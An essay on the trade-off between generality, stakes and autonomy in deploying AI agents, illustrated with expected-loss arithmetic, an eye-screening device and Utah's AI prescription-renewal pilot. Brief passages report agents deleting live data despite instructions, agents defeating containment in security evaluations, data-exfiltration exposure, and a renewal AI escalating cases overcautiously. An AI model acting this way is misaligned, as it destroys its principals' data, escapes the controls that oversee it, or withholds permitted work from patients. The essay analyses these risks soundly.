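# Generality, Stakes and Autonomy: Which One to Give Up When Deploying AI

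## The three properties and the claim that only two can be combined

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files, querying databases, making payments and sending messages, while a plain chatbot only produces text. Most current agents run on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, and a user can give the same agent a new kind of job just by describing it. Anyone who puts an agent to work settles, deliberately or not, how wide a range of jobs it will take on, how much harm it can do by getting one wrong, and how far its actions take effect before a person looks at them.

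Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, has argued since 2025 that no real deployment of an AI agent can yet combine more than two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where mistakes have serious consequences, and acting without human review. If he is right, a hospital, bank or software company that deploys an agent has to decide which one to give up.

### Three matters of degree

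Generality is the range of tasks a system can do on instruction, without anyone rebuilding it. A spam filter has very low generality because it only sorts mail, while an office assistant that can both plan a trip and reconcile a spreadsheet has very high generality.

Stakes are the harm a mistake can do, judged by its size, whether it can be undone, and who bears it. A bad film recommendation can waste an evening. A wrong dose of insulin can kill, and the patient bears that harm rather than the vendor.

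Autonomy is the extent to which a system's actions take effect without a person reviewing them first. A spell-checker that underlines a word and changes it only if the user clicks has almost none, while a bank's fraud system that blocks a card before anyone reviews the decision has a great deal.

All three properties come in degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades autonomy and generality from 0 to 5, adapting its autonomy scale from the car industry's levels of driving automation. Instead of stakes, it uses "efficacy", which combines how much an agent can change its environment with the kind of environment it acts in. That environment can be a simulation that someone can reset, a world the agent reaches only through people, or the physical world, where effects persist. Efficacy measures the power to act rather than the harm from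 acting wrongly, but the two usually rise together. The paper scores four systems, including AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Waymo's driverless car.

| System | Generality | Efficacy | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The two language models in the table are long out of date, and four hand-picked systems prove nothing about what is possible. The pattern is still suggestive, because only the Waymo car scores 4 on both efficacy and autonomy, and it can only drive. Claude scores in the middle of every column, which shows that a deployer can also give up a little of each property instead of all of one.

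Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and environment. Stakes in particular depend mostly on the deployment. The same model that drafts a birthday message at no risk to anyone can move a company's money if it is given different permissions.

Autonomy and stakes are easy to confuse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a medical AI that suggests diagnoses for a doctor to review with one that administers treatment through connected devices. The second system has more power over the patient and also lacks the doctor's review, so the example changes both properties at once. If stakes are defined as the harm a mistake does when nobody stops it, a wrong dose is a high-stakes error in both cases, but only in the first is there a doctor who could catch it. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) consider autonomy by itself in *Fully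 Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, and argue that risk to people grows as users cede more control. Their conclusion, stated in the title, goes much further than Narayanan's.

### The claim and its reasoning

Narayanan made this claim in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said that "for the time being, you can have only two out of these three properties": general-purpose, deployed in high-stakes scenarios, and automated. He used "general-purpose" to mean an agent, based on a language model, that takes instructions for different tasks, unlike traditional software built for one task.

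The idea is older than its three-part form. In December 2024 the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his weblog a passage by Narayanan and colleagues about a "capability-reliability gap". They argue that a system may be able to do a task, but not reliably enough for anyone to take the human out of the loop, as with a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. The next year, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation between Narayanan and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, added the consequences of errors. Narayanan explains that agents do well in some settings and badly in others largely because errors do little harm in some and much more in others. He found OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, more useful than a shopping agent, because the shopping agent takes consequential actions in the real world.

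The argument starts from the premise that general agents are unreliable, which is different from being incapable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Narayanan's own group, defines reliability by how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely a system behaves, and reports that it has risen much more slowly than accuracy. In the keynote, Narayanan illustrated the distinction with an agent that scores 70% on a test. It might always succeed on 70% of the tasks and always fail on the rest, in which case a company can deploy it on the tasks it handles. Or it might fail at random three times in ten on any task, which would make it nearly useless for automation. The benchmarks his group examined gave both kinds of agent the same score.

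Where mistakes are cheap, none of this matters much. Where they are costly, somebody has to catch them before they take effect, and once a person reviews each consequential action the agent is no longer autonomous. The only other ways out are to change the system or to change the setting. That leaves three arrangements:

- a narrow system, which somebody has built or restricted to do one defined task, and which may act alone even in a high-stakes setting;
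- a supervised general agent, whose consequential actions a person reviews or approves;
- a low-stakes autonomous agent, which takes on all sorts of work unreviewed, in places where mistakes are cheap or easy to undo.

People outside Princeton reason the same way. Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist and co-founder of AI21 Labs, told Fortune (2026) that always-on agents are fine for simple, low-stakes work with a high tolerance for error, such as reading 10,000 websites overnight and reporting the interesting parts. For business processes that a company must get right, he said the system has to be verifiable and repeatable, which weakens the promise of an agent that needs no attention. Shoham offers expert judgement without measurements, but he speaks as someone who sells AI to companies.

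Narayanan's claim that only two of the properties can be combined means that deployments with all three do not work out, though companies are free to try them. His keynote mentions companies that rushed to automate and then ran into problems, for instance when an agent deleted live business data.

A reader fairly objected in the comments on the published keynote that Narayanan had explained "general-purpose" but left "high-stakes" and "automated" vague, which made it hard to accept that only two of the three were feasible together. Narayanan linked to a longer note and replied that there is a logical reason to expect the trade-off, but that the claim is ultimately empirical. He was confident in it because, a year after first posting it, he had still not seen a convincing example of a deployed agent with all three properties. He thought that either substantial technical progress on reliability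 or a non-technical innovation such as insurance could overcome the trade-off.

The reply clarifies what kind of claim this is but answers only half of the complaint. If all three properties come in degrees, a defender can dismiss any apparent counterexample by saying that the stakes were not high enough or that a person was still involved somewhere. For example, an agent that pays out $50 refunds without review is low-stakes if each refund is judged separately, but perhaps not if a month of refunds is judged together. The claim can be tested only if someone sets the thresholds before looking at the cases. Narayanan has at least said what would impress him. Cotra asked about an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding but too slow and expensive to sell. He answered that it would be "super convincing", but added that he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would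 produce one.

He also prefers one of the arrangements. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that too much AI research aims to replace human labour and too little aims to build systems that work alongside people. They propose "white box" agents that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, though they accept that automation is sometimes good. A reader can reject their programme and still accept the two-of-three claim, which is about what works today and not about which arrangement is best.

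### A simple model of expected loss

A little arithmetic makes the trade-off easier to see. Expected loss, meaning the average loss over many months of running the same operation, is a product of four quantities:

expected loss = actions × error rate × share of errors not caught × loss per error

Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's safety as one minus the product of the probability that it violates a constraint and the average severity of the violation, following a 1981 formulation of risk by Kaplan and Garrick. The version above adds the number of actions and separates out the errors that a checker misses, because a deployer has some control over both.

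Each of the three arrangements mainly affects one factor. Narrowing the system lowers the error rate, supervision lowers the share of errors that nobody catches, and a low-stakes setting caps the loss per error.

Suppose an online shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month and gets 2% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $50. If nobody checks its decisions, it makes 200 errors and the shop loses $10,000. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors reduces them to 60 and the loss to $3,000. The shop could instead use a narrow system that handles only the 8,000 routine requests and passes the other 2,000 to staff. If that system gets 0.2% of its requests wrong, it makes 16 errors and the shop loses $800. A third option is to keep the general agent unreviewed but make refunds reversible for a week. If that lowers the average cost of a mistake to $10, the shop loses $2,000.

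| Arrangement | Requests handled by the system | Errors not caught | Loss per error | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agent, unreviewed | 10,000 | 200 | $50 | $10,000 |
| General agent with a reviewer | 10,000 | 60 | $50 | $3,000 |
| Narrow system, unreviewed | 8,000 | 16 | $50 | $800 |
| General agent, reversible refunds | 10,000 | 200 | $10 | $2,000 |

The $800 understates the cost of using the narrow system, because staff still have to decide the other 2,000 requests. If they also get 2% of those wrong, their 40 errors add $2,000 and bring the total to $2,800, hardly better than the general agent with a reviewer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) holds that engineers should count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and escalates to a person. That seems right as a judgement of the system,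 but the shop also has to count the cost of its staff's errors.

The example also depends on where the errors fall. Suppose the narrow system is the old agent with the awkward fifth of the requests removed. For it to make only 16 errors on the 8,000 routine requests, the other 184 must have been among the 2,000 awkward ones, an error rate of about 9%, and the shop must be able to identify those requests in advance. This is the same situation as in the keynote's 70% example. If the agent's errors are spread randomly across requests, turning away a fifth of the requests removes a fifth of the errors, and the error rate stays at 2%. In that case, only a differently built system would have a lower error rate.

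The agent could also cause a rare disaster, such as wiping the order records or paying out every open claim at once. If each request carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that costs $1 million, disasters cost an average of $100 per request, while the unreviewed agent's ordinary errors cost $1 (2% of $50). Over a month, that comes to $1 million against $10,000. If the chances are independent, the shop has about a 63% probability of at least one disaster in any given month.

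The safeguards that worked well against ordinary errors still leave large expected losses from disasters. If the reviewer also stops 70% of disasters, $300,000 of expected loss remains. If narrowing cuts the disaster rate tenfold, as it did the ordinary error rate, the narrow system's expected loss from disasters is still $80,000 a month, a hundred times its ordinary losses. Making small refunds reversible has no effect on the disaster.

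Better reliability could in principle solve this, but it would be very hard to show that it had. For the disaster's expected cost to be no more than that of the general agent's ordinary mistakes, its probability would have to fall to one in a million per request. To establish that with 95% confidence from experience alone, the shop would need about three million requests without an incident, which would take 25 years at 10,000 requests a month.

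So the shop is better off making the disastrous action impossible. Willison reasons the same way about security, where he calls blocking 99% of attacks "a failing grade". He describes a "lethal trifecta" of three properties that together expose an agent's data to theft, and says the only reliable defence is to remove one of them, usually the agent's ability to send data out. His case is stronger than the shop's in one respect, because attackers search for the 1% that gets through, but the same remedy works for accidents. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's authority as though it were an untrusted service account, with permissions and policy gates that the agent cannot waive. If the refund agent's credentials do not allow it to delete records or pay out more than $500 in a day, the disaster term falls to zero whatever the language model produces, provided that the limits hold.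 However, Pan and colleagues also cite cybersecurity evaluations in which agents defeated their containment.

This works for the shop because issuing refunds never requires deleting the order records. In many high-stakes settings, however, the dangerous action is the job itself. A system that sets insulin doses can't be barred from setting them, and a cap on the dose prevents the worst errors but still allows many harmful ones. In these settings, deployers have to choose between narrowing the system and supervising it.

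### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats errors as independent. Two hundred errors a month might be scattered, or they might all come from one misread policy change that affects every customer on the same afternoon. The average is the same either way, but the worst month is worse when errors cluster. Correlation also weakens the checking. To save on staff, a shop might have a second agent review the work of the one that issues refunds. But Pan and colleagues point to recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so their separate error rates can't simply be multiplied. A checker that catches 70% of planted errors may catch far fewer of the errors that an agent built on the same model actually makes. If it misses all of them, the loss goes back up to $10,000.

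At two minutes per request and $30 an hour, reviewing 10,000 requests costs $10,000 but prevents only $7,000 of losses. Review saves money only if the reviewer spends less than 84 seconds on each request, and a reviewer working that fast may not catch 70% of the errors. Including the disaster changes the result, because even an imperfect reviewer costs little compared with $1 million a month. Review therefore makes most sense when a shop can limit it to the few actions that could do great damage.

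An average also hides the spread of outcomes. A certain loss of $10,000 a month and a 1% monthly chance of losing $1 million have the same expected value, but a small shop that survives the first may not survive the second. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look fine in an average. They instead treat any decline in safety as violating a hard constraint.

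The example supplies the numbers for the formula, but in practice, Pan and colleagues complain, reports of AI failures rarely include the total number of actions the system took. Without that total, the error rate can't be calculated from the number of incidents. Even a well-measured rate applies only to the configuration it was measured on, so they advise retesting the affected parts whenever the model, the prompt or a tool changes. If developers update an agent every few weeks, the error rate used in the formula often comes from an earlier version.

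Finally, money is a poor measure of some harms. The $50 in the example could be a refund the shop paid by mistake. It could also be a refund the shop wrongly refused to a customer who needed it for rent, even though the shop's accounts would show that refusal as $50 saved.

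## The case for giving up generality

When the dangerous action is the job itself, as in insulin dosing, people who build and approve narrow systems restrict the job until they can measure the system's error rate before release. A narrow system may well make fewer errors than a general one, but the better argument for it is that someone can measure how often it errs. A general system's error rate depends on what users will ask, so nobody can plan around it. A regulator can approve a narrow device that misses one case in eight if doctors know that figure and plan around it.

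### Testing a system that does one job

The developer first sets an operating domain, meaning the inputs, places, patients and tasks for which the system will run. An eye-screening device might run only for adults with diabetes and no known eye disease, photographed with one model of camera, and everyone else would have to see a doctor.

The developer then lists the actions the system may take. A screening device might only be able to refer a patient to a specialist, tell the patient to return in a year, or ask for a better photograph. With so few actions, a reviewer can work out the worst consequence of each one beforehand. Ordinary software can also enforce the list, as it did with the refund agent's permissions.

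Testers use the domain to decide which patients to recruit, and the list of actions to decide what counts as a mistake. In screening, they usually report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. If a device flags 87% of 200 patients who have the disease, its true sensitivity probably lies between about 82% and 91%. When a quarter of patients have the disease, testers need about 800 volunteers to find those 200, which is a lot of work for one task but feasible for a company.

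The developer can also use the test results to decide when the system should hand a case to a person. As with the shop's awkward refund requests, handing cases over is worthwhile if the errors are concentrated in cases that the system can recognise, for instance by its low confidence. A stricter threshold catches more errors but takes more of the doctor's time, and the developer can measure this trade-off from the test data.

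After release, the developer has to check that the measured rates still hold, since clinics buy new cameras and their patients change. It compares a sample of the system's decisions with an expert's, watches for a jump in handovers, and retests whenever the software changes. If the results get worse, doctors can go back to checking every case.

With a general agent, this procedure fails at the first step, because nobody can state the operating domain. There is no fixed population of tasks from which to draw a representative sample, only the tasks users have asked for so far. For example, an agent might get 1% of filing tasks and 20% of billing tasks wrong. If billing makes up 5% of its work and filing the rest, its overall error rate is just under 2%. If users discover that it can do billing and the share rises to 30%, the error rate rises to 6.7%, even though the software has not changed.

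Testing each task separately would solve the problem for two tasks. For 50 tasks at 800 cases each, the developer would need 40,000 cases, all judged by experts, and users could still bring a task that wasn't tested. Generality also makes the later steps harder. A confidence score that separates good answers from bad ones in filing may not do so in billing, and no short list can cover the worst consequences of an agent that can run any command.

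Driverless taxi companies follow a similar procedure when they keep their cars to tested areas. Narrowness makes the testing possible, but somebody still has to do it well, as hospitals learned from a sepsis alarm sold by the medical records company Epic.

### Eye screening as the precedent

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina. It can cause blindness, and people often notice nothing until it is advanced, so doctors advise regular checks for everyone with diabetes. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a device now sold as LumineticsCore, which reads photographs of the retina and gives a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images.

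*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The developers locked the software beforehand, so they couldn't adjust it as results came in. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training, because such staff would operate the device in practice. Specialist photographers then took a more thorough set of images of each participant, which an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded. The trial therefore compared the device with a better examination, rather than with a second reading of the same photographs.

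The trial's designers had set minimums of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity in advance. Among the 819 participants with complete results, the device reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

These figures look modest for a device that works alone. If 100 people in a group of 1,000 have the disease, the device catches about 87 and misses 13. It also refers about 84 of the 900 healthy people, so nearly half of its referrals are false alarms. But a false alarm leads to a visit to a specialist, and a patient whom the device misses should be screened again a year later. By restricting the device to screening, its makers reduced the harm its mistakes can do. An eye-treatment system with the same error rates would be much harder to justify.

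The 2018 authorisation covers only adults aged 22 and over. Clinics may not use the device on pregnant patients, on people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, or on anyone who has had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. The device does not test for other eye diseases, so a negative result does not rule out glaucoma.

Newer results support the device's usefulness more clearly than they support the accuracy of such systems in general. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to either an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or the usual referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, all the patients in the first group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of those in the second. The researchers ran a new trial because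 the patients were younger than the device's authorisation allows, and a narrow system's domain should expand through such trials.

Systems that do the same narrow job can differ widely in accuracy. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (Lee et al., 2021) compared the seven systems on images from 23,724 US veterans and found that sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. A good trial of one system would therefore have been no evidence for the others.

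### Utah's prescription renewals

IDx-DR's makers built it for one job, whereas the company Doctronic began with a chatbot that discusses any health problem and then narrowed what the chatbot could do. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first state-approved programme in the US in which an AI system can legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions. The state's AI policy office runs the programme as a "regulatory sandbox", in which the state agrees not to enforce certain licensing rules against one company for a limited time.

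The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it started there because the task is narrow and "the safety question is easy to state plainly". It adds that, as a general rule, it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

The full terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A patient first proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for, how well it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines,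 recent illness and blood tests.

If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves the renewal. It must pass the case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient's condition suggests the drug may be doing harm. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can send it back.

The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or alter a treatment plan, and after a limited number of renewals the patient must see a clinician. Its list of permitted drugs, or formulary, has 192 entries in the agreement, although other accounts give 191 or "approximately 190". The list includes common drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, depression and contraception. The office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital,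 a headache drug. In a May 2026 policy memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) states that the formulary excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

Physician review falls away in three phases.

| Phase | Patients, under the signed agreement | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
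| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

This resembles the procedure for the eye device, but Doctronic has narrowed the outputs much more than the inputs. The eye device receives photographs of a retina, while the chatbot receives whatever a patient types about any of some 190 drugs and any other health problems.

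That makes representative testing harder. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, there would be an average of about 1.3 patients per drug, and most patients would be on the most common drugs. The state seems to have recognized this problem, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 filled prescriptions within each group of medications before that group can move to phase two. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the original formulary, that would be 2,250 prescriptions in total.

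Even 250 renewals is a small sample for detecting rare, serious errors. If physicians find no dangerous renewals among them, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1.2%. That still allows for one dangerous renewal in a hundred, which would be far too many for blood thinners, though perhaps tolerable for vitamin supplements, if renewing those can be dangerous at all.

The agreement also names the measures the state will use to judge the system, such as how often physicians agree with it, but sets no pass mark for any of them. It is less clear what would have counted as failure for Doctronic than for Abràmoff and colleagues' trial, where everyone had agreed on that beforehand.

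The evidence from before the launch was thin as well. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which its AI and the clinician gave the same top diagnosis 81% of the time and compatible treatment plans 99.2% of the time. Two of the company's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug.

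### Five months under supervision

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results the state published in May 2026 from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the rest. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, and in 97% of cases either the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases and escalated them. Physicians judged 69% of those escalations correct and 31% overly cautious.

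For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended 720 renewals and escalated the other 280. The first physician accepted about 655 of the renewals and the second accepted about 43 more, leaving 22 that neither accepted. Of the escalations, about 193 were justified and 87 were unnecessary.

The reviewers may have been honest, but they were Doctronic's own physicians grading Doctronic's product. The 97% agreement rate is also generous, because only disputed renewals went to a second physician, whose review could raise the rate but not lower it. A second physician would probably have disputed some of the 655 renewals that the first accepted.

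The state's best reply is that doctors also disagree with each other. Utah reported in slides for its Medical Licensing Board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally carried mild risk. If two competent doctors differ on 9% of renewals, no system can be expected to agree with one of them much more than 91% of the time. This is a reasonable defence of the 91%, but it also shows the limits of agreement as a measure. The eye trial avoided this problem by comparing the device with a more thorough examination. In Utah, the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss something it had failed to ask about.

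The main limitation is that the figures come from phase one, when a physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They suggest roughly how often the AI and a doctor would disagree, but they don't measure what happens to patients when nobody checks first. In phase two, the 65 renewals per 1,000 that the first physician questioned would go to the pharmacy before a physician questioned them.

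Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases that physicians thought it had escalated too cautiously. Patients would benefit, since 87 unnecessary escalations per 1,000 requests waste a lot of time. But the company can't loosen the threshold for those 87 cases alone, so the system may also approve some of the 193 requests it was right to escalate. Someone would have to measure the agreement rates again after such a change.

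The monitoring planned for phase three would be slow to detect a problem of that kind. Suppose the system issued 10,000 renewals in a month and ten of them were dangerous. A random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, though pharmacists and patients might report some of them.

### The doctors' objections

Alan Smith, a family physician who heads the Medical Licensing Board, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from news reports of its launch. The story, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the pilot. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They mainly feared that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight.

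The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division pointed out that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal, and that the pilot could not advance without consistent evidence of safety. They also complained that the board members had written their letter outside a public meeting. Their reply is convincing about phase one, but the board was worried about later phases, for which the state could offer only staged checks and its power to cancel the pilot. The state also invited the board to help review the data, and the two have since set up a working group.

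The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, objected in June that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the tool is safe to use independently. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed tests of whether the system misses significant problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or works worse for some groups of patients. A good pivotal trial would answer these questions.

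A second objection is that renewals are tied to the rest of a patient's care. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article in JAMA Health Forum, notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on their other health problems. Even a correct automated renewal can remove a visit at which a doctor would have found something else, and no measure of renewal accuracy would detect that.

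The state itself was concerned about the missing medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not reliably a recent kidney test, a new pregnancy, or a diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring Doctronic either to retrieve each patient's full record or to arrange a free telehealth visit, but decided that Doctronic need only recommend these options and record why patients declined.

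The memo's reasoning deserves consideration because it compares the AI with real practice instead of an ideal doctor. Covering clinicians often work through queues of refill requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists are already allowed to dispense some emergency refills based on their own records. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement would shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help. If the alternative to an imperfect renewal is no medicine, withholding the renewal can also harm patients. The memo also cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the US to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed.

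The memo concedes, however, that a full record matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. It also argues that a full record would add little safety because the formulary already leaves out the drugs most sensitive to recent test results. But it later proposes that Doctronic should have current laboratory results on file before renewing certain blood thinners, and a recent blood test for anyone taking the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which are on the formulary. These safeguards are sensible, but there would be little need for them if the formulary were as safe as the argument assumes.

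The office had also found that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the disclaimer and exempting renewals from the cap. Companies in the sandbox must now carry insurance against harm from the AI or set aside their own funds to cover it.

### The current phase and the October expansion

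In July 2026 physicians were still reviewing every Doctronic order, according to ABC News, and the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot's first year ended in October 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may grant 12-month extensions, which are not automatic, and each group of drugs still needs the office's approval to leave phase one. According to the March article in JAMA Health Forum, no independent evaluation was planned, but the state had begun one by the time it presented the early data to the board.

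Utah has expanded the programme. Legion Health already had an agreement to renew maintenance drugs for mental illness, and in October the state announced pilots with three more companies. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise programmes for women, and Nolla Health will treat acne. These three pilots could eventually supply medications and care plans without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). The state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

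Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's in one respect. Its AI issues first prescriptions, so it has to judge what is wrong with patients no doctor has yet assessed. In return, the state has narrowed almost everything else about the AI's task. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the system works from photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and can choose only among treatment plans approved in advance. It can prescribe creams and gels such as tretinoin but no pills, and it must turn away or escalate minors, pregnant patients and severe cases. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a physician reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them. Later, physicians check a weekly sample.

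The state has also been more explicit about failure this time. For pilots of this type, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires at least 95% agreement with physicians, and no missed exclusions, before the AI may act first. In the office's description, two independent physicians approve each prescription during the first stage, which is stricter than the first stage ASCO AI in Oncology describes. A severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and puts physicians back in charge of every prescription.

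Nolla says that clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, which would meet the threshold, but that is the company's own figure. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised with ASCO AI in Oncology the separate question of whether the system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, a requirement that a state can't waive.

Nolla's system is limited to a few creams and fixed treatment plans, which makes it much closer to the eye device than to the chatbot Doctronic started with. Utah has let an AI make a decision that carries more responsibility by greatly reducing the number of decisions it can make.

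## The case for giving up autonomy

Nolla could narrow its system because every patient would come with the same problem. An office manager who wants one agent to answer suppliers, repair a spreadsheet and book travel can't list every task in advance, and neither can a programmer whose next bug could be anywhere. They can still keep a general agent's mistakes from doing harm by having a person check its work before it takes effect.

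The practical argument for giving up autonomy is that a human reviewer catches the agent's errors. The moral and political argument is that somebody should answer for decisions that affect other people, and that people should keep making some decisions themselves, however reliable machines become.

### The reviewer supplies the missing reliability

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, in which a person reviews an agent's output before it takes effect, from automation, in which the output is the final action. Coding assistants and search tools are usually examples of augmentation, while customer-service chatbots and unattended workflows are examples of automation. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable as an autonomous system.

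Suppose a programmer needs an hour to write a change and ten minutes to check one that an assistant wrote. If the assistant's version is wrong, the programmer writes the change from scratch. A change then takes 16 minutes on average if the assistant is right 90% of the time, and 40 minutes if it is right half the time. The assistant saves time as long as it is right more than one time in six. But if it works unattended on ten changes that all have to be right, even an assistant that is right 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance of success.

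This helps explain why programmers adopted coding assistants so widely while the assistants still made many mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues credit human review, but programmers can also often run automatic tests in seconds and restore an earlier version of the code, so an error they miss may do little harm. They therefore often give up some stakes along with autonomy. Written instructions are a poor substitute for these protections. An AI assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

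The calculation also assumes that checking is much faster than doing the work. If the check took 50 minutes, the 90% assistant would save only four minutes per change. And it assumes that the programmer notices every error, but human reviewers often miss some.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering it. Execution, meaning coding and debugging, was perhaps a third of the work to begin with, so he roughly estimates that even an assistant that coded instantly would make an engineer only about one and a half times as productive. Delivery includes understanding the code well enough to be accountable for releasing it, and he argues that AI is not shrinking that part. He compares the engineer to a crane operator, who leaves the lifting to the machine but stays in control of it.

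### Building agents for collaboration

Narayanan complains that the industry builds one kind of agent and calls it an automation agent when it runs without a user interface. He thinks developers should build automation agents differently from agents that people work with directly, in the software around the model and in the later stages of the model's training. A company that automates refunds wants the same request to produce the same decision every time, whereas a novelist who asks for plot ideas wants variety.

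Developers can already adjust a model's consistency to some extent through "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a brainstorming tool could score highly on consistency and still be bad at its job, so they let deployers leave out measures that conflict with a tool's purpose.

A collaboration agent still needs some kinds of reliability. The novelist's agent may suggest anything, but it should not delete the manuscript. It should also help its reviewer find mistakes by giving more confidence to its correct work than to its errors, an ability Rabanser and colleagues call "discrimination". They describe a code-review agent that reports about 70% confidence in every bug it flags. Even if 70% of those bugs are real, the scores don't show the programmer which ones to check. If the agent ranked its findings well, the programmer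 could spend most of the time on the doubtful ones.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run alone on simple tasks. The paper defines five levels by the role left to the user, and illustrates them with a single agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same. The user asks it to help explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

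| User's role | What happens to the request | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes lines of code. | The user controls every step, and the agent acts only when asked or after the user accepts a suggestion. |
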